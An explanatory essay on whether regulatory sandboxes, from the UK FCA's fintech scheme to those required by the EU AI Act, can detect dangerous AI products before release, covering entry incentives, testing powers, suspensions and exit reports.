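# Regulatory Sandboxes as a Way to Assess Dangerous AI Models Before Release

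## What a regulatory sandbox is and what it would have to achieve

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, for a limited time and on agreed terms, usually before putting the product on sale. Some schemes relax certain rules during the test, while others keep every rule in place and offer advice. Financial regulators ran the first schemes, mainly to help new firms reach customers sooner. The European Union now requires its member states to set up sandboxes for artificial intelligence. For AI, regulators also need to know whether supervised testing can reveal that a model is dangerous in time to stop its release, a question that financial regulators hardly had to face.

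### From financial services to AI

The name and basic design of the regulatory sandbox come from the UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), a feasibility report to the Treasury, proposed a "safe space" in which businesses could try out products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. Start-ups had to spend time and money getting authorised before they could find out whether anybody wanted their product, and established firms worried that the FCA would later take action against them for trying something new. For start-ups, the FCA proposed a restricted authorisation that covered only the test. For firms that were already authorised, it proposed guidance on how the rules applied, a waiver of particular rules, or a letter promising no enforcement action over the test.

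Regulators had run similar trials before the term "regulatory sandbox" existed. In 2004 the central bank of the Philippines let two telecommunications companies pilot mobile money under relaxed rules and close supervision. It issued formal guidelines on electronic money in 2009.

A firm that wanted to join the FCA's scheme had to show that its product was new, that consumers stood to benefit and that the firm needed a sandbox to test it. A case officer then agreed with the firm how large the test would be, what to measure and how to protect customers. The firm ran the test, usually on real customers, and wrote a final report. Under the FCA's design, the regulator would review that report and the firm would then decide whether to launch. The FCA thought it should keep the right to close a trial early, but the sandbox had no step for approving the product. Firms on a restricted authorisation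 did need the FCA to lift the restrictions before a full launch, a requirement of ordinary financial licensing that would have applied without the sandbox.

The scheme opened in June 2016. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), 146 firms applied to the first two rounds, the FCA accepted 50, and 41 of those had tested or were testing by October 2017. Around 90% of the firms that completed a test in the first round were moving towards a wider launch, and about a third of those that tested had substantially changed their business model before launch. The FCA counted both figures as success, which makes sense for a scheme meant to promote competition. Every firm needed an exit plan so that its test could end at any point with little harm to customers. The only exit listed among the report's successes happened because too few customers had signed up. These are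 good signs that a regulator and a company can work closely on a live product, but they are little evidence of how such a scheme would handle a product that should never launch.

Other countries copied the idea quickly. More than 70 jurisdictions had regulatory sandboxes by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025). The schemes also spread to energy, transport, health and telecommunications, and the UK and Norway were running them for AI products by 2022 (Marcelin, 2026, *AI regulatory sandboxes*). Some later schemes don't relax any rules. The French data protection authority calls its scheme a "sandbox" rather than a "regulatory sandbox" because joining it doesn't exempt participants from any legal duty.

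The European Commission brought the idea into AI law with the AI Act, which it proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024. Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to get at least one sandbox running. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), and the deadline is now 2 August 2027, according to the current text of *Article 57* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act.

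By then, the aims had widened to include finding dangers as well as helping companies sell products. *Recital 139*, a paragraph of the Act's preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu, still lists innovation and faster access to the market, especially for small companies. But it also lists giving authorities a better understanding of "emerging risks", and it calls for testing to stop where a provider cannot adequately reduce a significant risk.

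### The legal scheme, the isolated computer and the government test

The word "sandbox" causes some confusion. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*, traces it to computer science, where it means something other than a supervisory scheme.

A technical sandbox is an isolated computing environment where software runs without reaching outside systems, and using one does not require a regulator. A security researcher, for example, can open a suspicious file on a simulated computer with no network connection to see what it does without letting a virus spread. Developers test AI agents in much the same way. The FCA's 2015 report also distinguished technical sandboxes from regulatory ones. It suggested that industry build a "virtual sandbox" for testing products on existing data without putting customers at risk, and noted that the FCA might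 have less oversight of the testing there.

A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, often lets real people use the product. In one test that the FCA supervised, customers filled in an online questionnaire and software automatically sent them investment advice. A qualified adviser then checked the advice, and the firm told customers not to act on it until a second message confirmed that it was suitable. The software was not isolated, so customers' protection depended on the agreed terms and the adviser's check.

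Government testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, shares a purpose with sandboxes but is usually not called a sandbox. In pre-deployment testing, a government body or outside evaluator examines a model before its release. For example, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) might get access to an unreleased model and test how far it can break into a mock company network. They want to know what the model can do, whereas sandbox supervisors mostly want to know whether a product meets the rules.

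These arrangements can overlap. Buscemi and colleagues propose adding a technical testing environment to the EU's regulatory sandboxes, since an authority that offers only legal guidance may never see the product run. Government testers also need isolated machines for their more hazardous experiments. Still, good results from one arrangement do not carry over to another, because a secure computer gives nobody the power to stop a release and a well-drafted legal agreement does not make tests better at detecting danger.

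### What the developer knows and the regulator does not

A regulator assessing an AI product starts out knowing less about it than the company that built it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists information that developers often keep to themselves: which data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development, and how their models did on internal evaluations. Developers withhold some of this for ordinary reasons, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure.

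*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores large AI developers on how much they disclose, gives a rough measure of the gap. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the 2025 edition changed what it measured, so the fall is hard to interpret and matters less than the low score itself. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens once people use their models. They tended to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but with too little about their methods for outsiders to judge the results well.

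A sandbox could narrow this gap by getting the developer to share what it knows. If a company's own tests have shown that its model gives usable help with making a pathogen, the regulator could learn that in an afternoon if the company chose to share the results. But the developer may not know about the danger either. The model may have refused such requests in every test so far, yet would comply if someone used a trick that nobody has tried. The company's files would contain no record of this weakness, so finding it would require new testing, which might still miss it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats gaps in scientific understanding as a separate problem from developers' secrecy. This distinction matters for sandboxes because getting developers to share information solves only the secrecy problem.

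Companies lack information too. A firm that builds a tool for ranking job applicants may not be sure how the authorities will apply discrimination law to it, while the authorities have never seen how the tool treats different groups of applicants. The AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk and subjects them to strict duties because of how they are used. In a sandbox, the firm gets guidance and the regulator gets to examine the tool. This exchange is fair when the firm is mainly worried about the law, but less clearly so when it is mainly worried about what the tests might find.

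### Models, systems and the moment of release

What a sandbox can cover depends largely on how the AI Act defines a few terms. An AI model is the trained component, and an AI system is the product built around it. According to the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The same language model may be used in a chatbot, a tool for hospital staff and a program that writes code, each of which is a separate system. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks and be built into many such products.

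The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, whether or not users pay. Placing on the market means making the system or model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of business. Supervised testing in real-world conditions does not count as placing on the market if the provider meets the Act's conditions, so a product can be tested with real users before it is legally released.

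Both of those definitions mention models as well as systems, but the definition of a regulatory sandbox does not mention models. It describes a framework in which providers develop and test "an innovative AI system" under a sandbox plan, the document in which provider and authority agree the aims, methods, duration and conditions of the test. The European Commission's page also describes real-world testing as testing a system "for its intended purpose". An authority can check a hiring tool against its intended purpose. With a frontier model, much of the worry is about uses its developer never intended, and about dangers that would turn up in every product built on it. A test of one such product might miss both.

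### The argument in four premises

For a sandbox to keep a dangerous model from the public, four things have to be true:

1. Risky products enter the sandbox, and enter before their release.
2. The tests reveal the danger.
3. The regulator can act on what it learns.
4. The developer complies.

Each premise depends on the one before it, so losses accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a hundred dangerous models and each step works 80% of the time. Then 80 models enter the sandbox, the tests expose 64 of them, the regulator is able to act on about 51, and developers comply in about 41 cases. If only ten models enter, the sandbox can catch at most ten, even if every later step works perfectly.

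A sandbox can work well for the products inside it without reducing the danger from risky products that stay out. Joining is voluntary in the EU, as Marcelin notes. Developers might stay away, or submit a harmless product and withhold the worrying one. A scheme's rules can also exclude developers. Ruschemeier argues that large technology companies should not be allowed to use sandboxes, because the benefits ought to go to smaller competitors. That is reasonable if the scheme is meant to promote competition, but it would exclude many of the companies with the resources to build frontier models.

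If the tests miss a danger, the regulator may end up worse informed than before, because it now has a reason to feel reassured. Testers look for dangerous capabilities, which are things the model can do that could cause serious harm. Finding them depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most the model can do. Testers also need to know whether the model's safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions, hold up against someone trying to get past them. Weak testing of either gives much the same result as thorough testing of a safe model. At the end of a test, the authority writes an exit report on what it did and learned, and the provider may use that report as evidence that it complies with the Act, even if the tests missed a danger.

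To stop a dangerous release, a regulator needs the legal power to keep the product off the market, which is separate from the power to halt a test inside a sandbox. Without it, the regulator can only ask the developer to hold the product back, and the developer can refuse. The FCA could rely on its licensing rules, but in most cases a company needs no authorisation to sell an AI system in the EU.

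If the developer does not comply, the public is exposed even though the regulator has found the danger and made its decision. A company may turn down a request because a competitor is about to release something similar. It may fight an order in court, or obey it in one country and release the model in another. Even a well-meaning developer may act too late, because withdrawing a model from sale does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. A developer may also change course because of the test results, without any request or order. The FCA's first participants often did so, but the change usually gave them a better product to sell, whereas a developer who holds back a finished model gives up revenue.

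## How a sandbox works under the EU AI Act

Suppose a company has built software that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor, and wants to sell it to private hospitals across Europe. The AI Act classes emergency triage systems as high-risk. Once the relevant duties apply, the company will have to complete a conformity assessment before selling the software, showing that it meets requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight, among other things. The company isn't sure what these requirements mean for a triage tool and has tried the software only on records from one hospital, so it applies to join a sandbox.

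Articles 57 to 61 contain most of the rules that apply in a sandbox. Article 57 sets out the duties and powers of authorities and participants. *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, on ai-act-law.eu, reproduces the article as amended in July 2026. Article 58 requires the European Commission to write more detailed rules. The Commission circulated a draft of these in late 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), and the final version may differ. Article 59 covers reusing personal data, and Articles 60 and 61 cover tests on real people.

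### Getting in and agreeing a plan

Any company that develops AI systems can apply. Under the draft, the application must concern a system that is not yet on the market or that the company is about to change substantially. The authority has three months to decide, and rejected companies can appeal. Small companies take part for free unless their project causes exceptional costs. Larger ones may have to pay a fee in proportion to the authority's costs. A company with no office in the EU must pay a fee and appoint a representative who can answer for it legally.

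The draft lists five things for the authority to weigh when it chooses between applicants: whether the company faces regulatory or practical problems that call for a sandbox, how much regulators could learn and apply elsewhere, what the project would do for the public interest, how mature and economically viable the project is, and how new the system is. The triage tool would do well on most of these. The list is a minimum, so an authority could also consider how dangerous the product might be, but it doesn't have to.

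The company and the authority then agree on the sandbox plan. It must state the objectives, an end date, the legal requirements they will examine, and whether the system uses personal data. If it does, a data protection authority also takes part. Where necessary, the plan also includes safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. For the triage tool, a plan might run for eight months, focus on accuracy and human oversight, and require the company to report, within a day, any case in which the tool delayed a patient's care.

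Much of what the authority learns depends on the plan. If the plan covers only adults, nobody has to check how the tool ranks children. The European Commission's draft lets the authority ask for more information during the test, but Article 57 doesn't require it to run the tool itself or have someone else run it.

### Tests on records and tests on patients

The company first needs data from hospitals' old emergency records. Hospitals collected these records to treat patients, and data protection law restricts other uses. Article 59 lets participants reuse such records inside a sandbox to develop a system that serves a substantial public interest, for example in health care, if anonymous or artificial data would not work. The company must delete the records afterwards. Until then, it must keep them in an isolated computing environment that only authorised staff can enter, which is the only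 part of the legal scheme that requires something close to a technical sandbox.

Say the company runs the tool on 20,000 old records and compares its rankings with what later happened to the patients. It finds that the tool gives women with heart attacks a lower priority than men with heart attacks. Article 57 requires "adequate mitigation" of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights found during development or testing, but does not define "adequate". The company might retrain the tool on more women's records, or have nurses rank every patient with chest pain instead of the tool. The authority's job then includes checking whether the remedy works.

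Old records can't show whether a busy nurse will notice when the tool makes a mistake. To find out, the company needs to test the tool in real-world conditions, with actual patients. It can do this as part of its sandbox plan or without joining a sandbox.

Outside a sandbox, Article 60 requires the company to submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules this out. The test may last six months and be extended by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the tool's recommendations. The second requirement is hard to meet in an emergency department, because a two-hour wait can't be undone. A careful company would have a nurse rank every patient first and use the tool only as a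 second opinion.

Patients must also agree to take part. Under Article 61, the company has to tell them beforehand what the test is for, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause, and how they can ask staff to disregard the tool's recommendation. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have the company delete their data. The only exception to the consent requirement is for law enforcement, where asking for consent might defeat the purpose of the test.

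Patients who arrive unconscious cannot consent, so a test that follows these rules would leave out some of the people for whom a wrong ranking is most dangerous. EU law on medical devices is more flexible, since it allows doctors, under strict conditions, to enrol emergency patients first and ask for consent later.

Article 76 requires authorities to check that tests inside a sandbox meet the conditions of Article 60, including consent, although the titles of Articles 60 and 61 refer only to tests outside sandboxes. It also lets authorities waive two of those conditions inside a sandbox, the time limit and the special protection for people who are vulnerable because of their age or a disability. Tests inside a sandbox can therefore face looser rules than tests outside, on the theory that the authority is watching more closely.

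The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, added another way to test without a sandbox. The new Article 60a lets member states create their own frameworks for real-world tests of high-risk AI in certain regulated products, such as machinery, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* lists 2 August 2026 as the date the new testing rules start to apply. A company that mainly wants to test its product on people can often do so without a sandbox supervisor.

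### What a suspension stops

Suppose retraining doesn't help, and nurses in the live test defer to the tool even when it is wrong. Article 57 lets the national authority suspend the test or the company's participation in the sandbox, either for a time or for good, if no mitigation would work. It must then inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models.

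It isn't clear how soon the authority can use this power. If the condition about mitigation applies only to ending the company's participation, the authority could halt a test as soon as it saw a problem. If the condition also applies to halting a test, the authority would first have to conclude that the problem couldn't be fixed. Recital 139 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) favours the second reading, because it provides for suspension only when mitigation fails. The question matters less for tests on real people, because Article 76 separately lets market surveillance authorities suspend or end such a test after a serious incident, or when they have grounds to think that the company is breaking the conditions for testing.

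If the authority suspends only the test, the company has to stop using the tool on patients under the sandbox plan but can still get advice. If it suspends participation, the company also loses the advice and the protection from fines that comes with following the plan. Neither decision stops the company from selling the tool.

The reason is that the sandbox has no approval step at which the authority could refuse. Under the European Commission's draft, completing a sandbox does not count as permission to put the system on the market. A company that leaves early doesn't need the sandbox's permission either, and can carry out its conformity assessment and start selling. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including emergency triage, the company does that assessment itself. If the tool also counts as a medical device, an outside body will usually have to check it, but that requirement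 comes from medical device law and applies whether or not the company joined a sandbox.

It is also unclear whether suspension stops development. Recital 139 refers to suspending "the development and testing process", whereas Article 57 mentions only testing and participation. A recital can help a court interpret an article but can't create a power that the article lacks. The company's engineers could keep working on the tool in their own offices during a suspension.

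Article 57 leaves the authority's ordinary powers intact, including its powers over products already on sale. What the authority learns in the sandbox could help it use those powers sooner and with better evidence. The sandbox adds the power to end an experiment the authority has agreed to host.

The gap is wider for the next year than it will be afterwards. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Cuatrecasas explains that if a company lawfully sells at least one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without extra obligations, as long as the design doesn't change. If an authority ejected a company from a sandbox in October 2027, the company could therefore start selling its tool in November and continue for years without meeting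 the AI Act's high-risk requirements, if no other law prevented it.

A provider suspended from one sandbox might also apply in another country. Marcelin warns that providers may choose less stringent sandboxes, since each member state runs and funds its own. The eligibility and selection criteria in the Commission's draft don't mention earlier suspensions elsewhere. The AI Office should have received notice of the first suspension, but Article 57 doesn't require it to warn other authorities or otherwise act on the notice.

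### Fines, damages and the exit report

In the usual sandbox model, regulators may grant individual exemptions from the rules, as Genicot (2025) notes in a report on putting the AI Act's sandboxes into practice. The AI Act relaxes the rules much less. Its requirements still apply in the sandbox, but authorities may not fine a participant for infringing them if it keeps to the plan and the agreed terms and follows the authority's guidance in good faith.

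The company is also protected from fines under other laws, such as data protection law, but only if the authority responsible for that law actively supervised the triage project and gave guidance on compliance. The protection covers only fines, so an authority can still order the company to correct a fault, and the company loses it by breaking the agreed terms or ignoring guidance. Whether the protection makes companies more open about their products' faults is a separate question, and it is of little use to a maker of high-risk systems until the high-risk duties begin.

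Participants remain liable for damage. If the tool sends a man with a stroke to the waiting room during the live test and the delay leaves him disabled, he can sue the company under ordinary law. The regulator's supervision is not by itself a defence. This arrangement seems sensible because protection from fines encourages companies to take part, while injured patients can still seek compensation.

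When the project ends, the company receives an exit report and, on request, written proof of the activities it completed successfully. It may use both documents in its conformity assessment or when a market surveillance authority inspects it. Those authorities, and the independent organisations that check some products before sale, must take the documents "positively into account" and speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. Under the European Commission's draft, completing a sandbox creates no presumption that the system complies with the Act, so the company must still demonstrate compliance.

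These rules work better for favourable exit reports than for unfavourable ones. Article 57 requires an exit report even for projects that went badly, but the company can choose whether to use it. The Commission and the European AI Board, on which the member states sit, may read the report only if the company agrees, and publication needs the explicit agreement of both the company and the authority. National authorities must publish annual reports, or abstracts of them, on their sandboxes' progress, and the full reports must cover incidents and lessons. If the triage tool's problem with women's heart attacks were recorded in an exit report that the company kept private, the authority that ran the test would know about it, but a hospital buyer in another country might never find out.

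### Legal advice or a place for testing

The sandbox can be read as mostly a structured conversation about the law, and calling it "testing" overstates what it does. Much of the text supports that reading. According to Recital 139, sandboxes should focus on issues that raise legal uncertainty. Article 57 lists five objectives: legal certainty, sharing good practice, innovation and competitiveness, learning by regulators, and faster access to the market. Finding dangerous products isn't one of them. Authorities must also use their discretion in a sandbox project "with the objective of supporting innovation in AI in the Union".

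The legal questions soon require practical testing. A company and a regulator can agree that a triage tool must be accurate for both sexes, but somebody has to run the tool to find out whether it is. Article 57 describes the sandbox as a place for development, training, testing and validation, and makes identifying risks part of the authority's supervision. The Commission's draft would require authorities to use existing facilities, including the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities, where companies can try out AI products. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes and AI innovation in Europe* compares these sites to "operational sandboxes" that could support the regulatory ones. Authorities would also have to publish useful benchmarks and testing tools from sandbox projects, as long as this doesn't infringe intellectual property.

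A policy note from the CybeRights Center (2026) argues for using sandboxes to test the law itself. It treats a sandbox as a "learning laboratory" that shows whether the rules can work in practice, as well as whether a given product complies with them. If three makers of triage tools all fail to work out what adequate human oversight means, the authority learns that the requirement may be unclear. That is valuable, but it doesn't show whether any of the tools is dangerous.

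The Act guarantees companies mainly legal dialogue in a sandbox, but it also allows authorities to do extensive testing. An authority could meet its duties with a plan, a series of meetings, a review of the company's own test results and an exit report. It could also spend months running the tool on difficult cases that the company had never seen. How much testing the authority does will depend on the plan and on its staff and budget, which Marcelin expects to differ between countries.

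### The state of the scheme in December 2026

Few of these sandboxes were running as the original deadline approached. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026) cites figures from the European Parliament's research service for August 2025: only Spain had a sandbox running, five member states were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had communicated no plans. The Spanish sandbox had hosted 12 high-risk systems. Shaping Tomorrow was still relying on the August 2025 figures in July 2026, and the number of sandboxes operating in December 2026 is uncertain. Article 57 requires the AI Office to publish an up-to-date list of planned and existing sandboxes.

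The new deadline of August 2027 gave member states more time to set up their sandboxes. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had asked for 2 December 2027, when the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin. The August date leaves companies a little time to use a sandbox before they have to comply. A country that opened its sandbox on the last permitted day and took the full three months to choose participants would admit its first companies in early November 2027, a month before the duties start.

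The Commission's implementing regulation was also late. The EU's data protection authority, the EDPS (2026), sent formal comments on the draft in March 2026, and in April Marcelin reported that the Commission had not yet adopted the rules. Member states had to design their sandboxes and recruit and train staff without them. In July the Digital Omnibus required the rules to also cover the governance of sandboxes, including the role of data protection authorities and coordination between countries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. It is unclear whether the Commission had adopted a final version by December 2026.

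The amendment also allows the AI Office to set up a sandbox at EU level, which would come closer to frontier models than any national sandbox. It would cover AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both. It would also cover AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A frontier developer's own chatbot could qualify, but the triage tool would not if its maker had built it on another company's model. The participant would still be the system, not the underlying model, and smaller companies would have priority access. The AI Office does not have to open such a sandbox. While the amendment was still a proposal, the law firm CMS expected the AI Office to run one from 2028 onwards, but the final Article 57 contains no start date.

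On 4 December 2026 the Council announced that member states had agreed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that it asks governments to set clear conditions for taking part, including on eligibility, liability and confidential information. It also recommends procedures for suspending or ending a test that is failing or potentially harmful. Another suggested condition is an "exit strategy", a plan for putting the product on the market after the test, whereas the FCA had used "exit plan" to mean a way to end the test safely.

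The Council recommendation that the Commission proposed in September would not bind member states, and it may hardly affect AI sandboxes. The Commission's press release, reproduced in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026), describes a framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, and the AI Act already has its own sandbox rules. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, still considers the proposal more than administrative coordination. He calls it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up, which could help build a shared European culture of innovation. If he is right, the recommendation would mainly make sandboxes more common and easier to join, and national authorities would still have to rely on other laws to keep a dangerous product off the market.

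## Whether risky products enter and developers speak freely

No company in the EU has to join an AI sandbox, however risky its product is. The maker of the triage tool could hire a lawyer, test the tool under Article 60, do its own conformity assessment and start selling without a sandbox authority ever seeing the tool. The first premise, that risky products enter a sandbox before release, therefore depends on what companies expect to gain by entering and what they fear.

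### What draws companies in and what keeps them away

The EU's sandboxes offer guidance from regulators, protection from fines, and documents that should speed up later checks. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, suggests that some providers may also join because they worry about missing a risk that others later decide they should have foreseen. Regulators would want such companies to join, but these companies may not be the ones with the most dangerous products.

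Ahern also gives several reasons for companies to stay out of a sandbox. A company may have to show its algorithms and trade secrets to officials who also deal with its competitors. If it is far from ready to comply, officials who look closely will notice and may suspend the test.

Other routes to the market may offer more. If a company follows harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies are still writing, its product will be presumed to comply with the AI Act. A sandbox can't provide that presumption. Advisers have told Ahern that larger companies may feel confident enough to rely on legal advice and conformity assessment, since a sandbox would prolong the process and duplicate work. Private firms also sell "Sandbox-as-a-Service" testing, which doesn't expose the customer to a regulator, so a company that suspects a serious fault can pay for a private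 test and keep the result to itself.

Some companies have still wanted to join. Spain received 44 applications in about a month for its first round and accepted 12. The accepted projects included a credit-scoring tool, a facial recognition system, software that checks job applications and an automated telephone service for monitoring patients. A mistake by any of these could do real harm, so risky products do sometimes enter voluntarily. But none of the projects that Ahern lists was a general-purpose model.

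The authority then selects from the companies that apply. In Spain's first round, the novelty or technical complexity of the product counted for 20% of the score. Ahern also cites advice from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that sandboxes work best for products close to launch. A test at that stage can examine a nearly finished product, but by then the company has spent most of its development budget and has more to lose if the test goes badly.

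### What the funding studies measured

The best evidence that sandboxes benefit companies concerns money from investors. In *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied the first five groups of firms in the FCA's sandbox, which entered between November 2016 and April 2019. The FCA had accepted 118 of 375 applicants. Excluding large or listed companies, such as HSBC and Lloyds, and firms with incomplete records left 56. Because the groups entered at different times, the researchers could compare firms that had just entered with firms that would enter later, a better comparison than with firms the FCA might never have accepted.

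The firms had about a 6% chance of raising money in any given quarter. Entering the sandbox raised that chance by about three percentage points, or roughly half. The amount they raised rose by about 15%, or $700,000 for an average-sized deal. The researchers also compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 outside firms of similar age, industry and location, and found almost the same increase. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating when the researchers checked, compared with 60% of the similar outside firms.

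*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) reached a different conclusion about the same sandbox. It paired each sandbox firm with a fast-growing start-up founded in the same industry and year. The sandbox firms were larger, with an average of 22 employees compared with 11, and raised money more often, in 17% of quarters compared with 13%. But it found no significant improvement after firms entered the sandbox. They had raised money in about 20% of quarters before entry and 16% afterwards. This suggests the sandbox mostly attracted and selected firms that were already doing well.

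The second study's funding comparison covered only 38 sandbox firms, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The two teams also used different statistical models. Both acknowledge that firms did not enter at random, so it is hard to tell which outcomes the sandbox caused. A study of safety would have the same problem. If careful companies are more likely to join, their products may cause fewer accidents even if the sandbox's tests find nothing.

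The rise in funding is evidence that sandboxes help firms raise money, which was one of the FCA's aims. Supporters of the EU's scheme cite it as evidence that sandboxes work, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, but neither study measured harm to customers. Investors fund products they expect to be profitable, and a profitable product can harm people who never bought it. A hospital might pay well for a triage tool that saves nurses' time, even if the tool mistakenly sends some patients to the back of the queue.

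The timing of the investment also calls for caution. Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised more money as early as the first quarter after entry, while the usual six-month test was still running. Investors seem to have responded partly to the FCA's decision to accept a firm, before they could know the result of its test. An AI company could likewise raise more money for a product that later fails.

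### How much danger a voluntary scheme can reach

An invented example shows how much a voluntary scheme can miss. Suppose companies are about to release ten equally dangerous products. One enters a sandbox, where tests catch 80% of the dangerous products that enter. To get the share of the total danger that the sandbox finds on average, multiply the share that enters by the share that the tests catch:

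0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or about 8%.

Perfect tests would raise the figure only to 10%, while getting a second company to join would raise it to 16% with the authority's existing tests. At this level of participation, an authority would gain more by spending money on bringing in another dangerous product than on perfecting its tests.

The result could be worse if some products are more dangerous than others. If the companies with the most worrying products stay away, the one product that enters might account for only 2% of the total expected harm. The same tests would then find 1.6% of the total.

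Self-selection can also mislead the regulator about products outside the sandbox. Suppose a hundred products are awaiting release, including the ten dangerous ones, and the sandbox admits 20 of the 90 safe products and one of the dangerous ones. Slightly under 5% of the products in the sandbox are dangerous, compared with 10% of all the products. Even with perfect tests, a regulator that judged the market by the products in its sandbox would think AI products about half as risky as they are.

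A danger can deter a company from entering a sandbox only if the company knows about or suspects it. If the maker of the triage tool doesn't know that its software ranks women with heart attacks too low, that fault won't affect its decision to apply. A voluntary scheme should therefore be better at attracting products with unknown faults than products whose faults the company wants to hide, though the authority still has to find the unknown faults.

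### Small firms and the largest developers

The AI Act gives small companies and start-ups free places and priority in national sandboxes. This makes sense because they are less able to pay for legal advice and testing. Critics cited in The Regulatory Review doubt that free places will be enough, since a small firm may lack the staff for the application and the supervision that follows.

Priority for small firms makes it less likely that the largest developers will take part. Spain accepted 12 of 44 applicants, which would have left little room for low-priority applicants. Large companies do sometimes join sandboxes, as HSBC and Lloyds did with the FCA's, which encouraged established firms and start-ups equally. But a frontier developer has its own lawyers and testers and may see little benefit in an AI Act sandbox. If one frontier developer stays out, the sandbox could miss more danger than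 if dozens of small companies stay out, because many other companies may build products on that developer's model.

A sandbox might still test a large developer's model indirectly. Suppose a start-up uses another company's general-purpose model to build a tool that advises nurses on drug doses, and the tests show that the tool sometimes confuses two drugs. The fault may lie in the model, in which case the authority would have learned about a problem that could affect other products too. But the model's developer isn't a participant, so it hasn't agreed to explain the fault or help fix it.

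Governments could make entry compulsory, but doing so for every high-risk system would require far more places than Spain's first round offered. Requiring it only for the most capable general-purpose models would be more realistic, since few companies make them. Compulsory entry would bring in companies that would otherwise stay away, but they might disclose only what the law requires, whereas companies that join for advice have some reason to describe their problems.

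### What a company gains by admitting a fault

A company inside a sandbox still has to decide how much to tell the regulator. Protection from fines should make disclosure easier, but only up to a point. Suppose a company discovers just before launch that its hiring tool marks down applicants over fifty. If it tells the authority, it must follow the authority's guidance or lose the protection. Say fixing the tool would cost €3 million in extra work and delayed sales. If the company says nothing and somebody finds the fault after launch, it faces a €10 million fine.

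If the chance of discovery is 10%, keeping quiet costs the company €1 million on average, which is less than admitting the fault. At 50%, it costs €5 million, which is more. With these invented figures, the two options cost the same at 30%. Damages and bad publicity would lower that threshold, while a more expensive repair would raise it. Whether protection from fines makes a company disclose a fault therefore depends heavily on how likely the company thinks discovery is. A regulator that inspects released products thoroughly can expect companies to disclose more before release.

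The authority advises a company on how to comply and may later have to punish it for failing to, and these two jobs can conflict. Spain has combined them most clearly. Its AI agency, AESIA, supervises companies under the AI Act and has a built-in sandbox, which Ahern says is meant to make compliance easier. The agency that answers a company's questions will later judge its product, and it may remember any problem the company mentioned.

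Putting advisers and inspectors in separate teams would help companies speak freely. The Czech Republic has moved towards this by asking its standards agency to create the sandbox. Under a strict separation, the hiring company could ask about its age problem without the inspectors hearing of it. But an adviser who learned of something dangerous couldn't responsibly keep it from them. A sensible rule would let advisers keep ordinary problems private and require them to report serious ones. Companies would probably become more open about small faults and legal doubts, but they would still have a reason to hide faults that might force them to abandon the product.

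Spain promises to keep participants' business plans, trade secrets and data permanently confidential, which should reassure companies worried about competitors but not those worried about the regulator. Strict secrecy can also prevent the public from learning what went wrong. An exit report could describe the tests, faults and repairs without revealing code or customer data, but under the present rules a company can refuse to let the authority publish it.

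Companies may also fear claims from people hurt during a test. *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI*, in The Regulatory Review, summarises a proposal by Truby and colleagues to free developers from liability while they test in a sandbox. Truby and colleagues expect this to encourage developers to work on riskier kinds of AI and test them under supervision. That could help with the first premise, but somebody else would have to bear the cost if a test injured a patient. Ahern suggests requiring participants to carry insurance that pays injured people. This seems the better remedy, because it makes the company's costs more predictable and still compensates the patient, though insurance for a very dangerous product might be expensive or impossible to buy.

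### The risks of a friendly regulator

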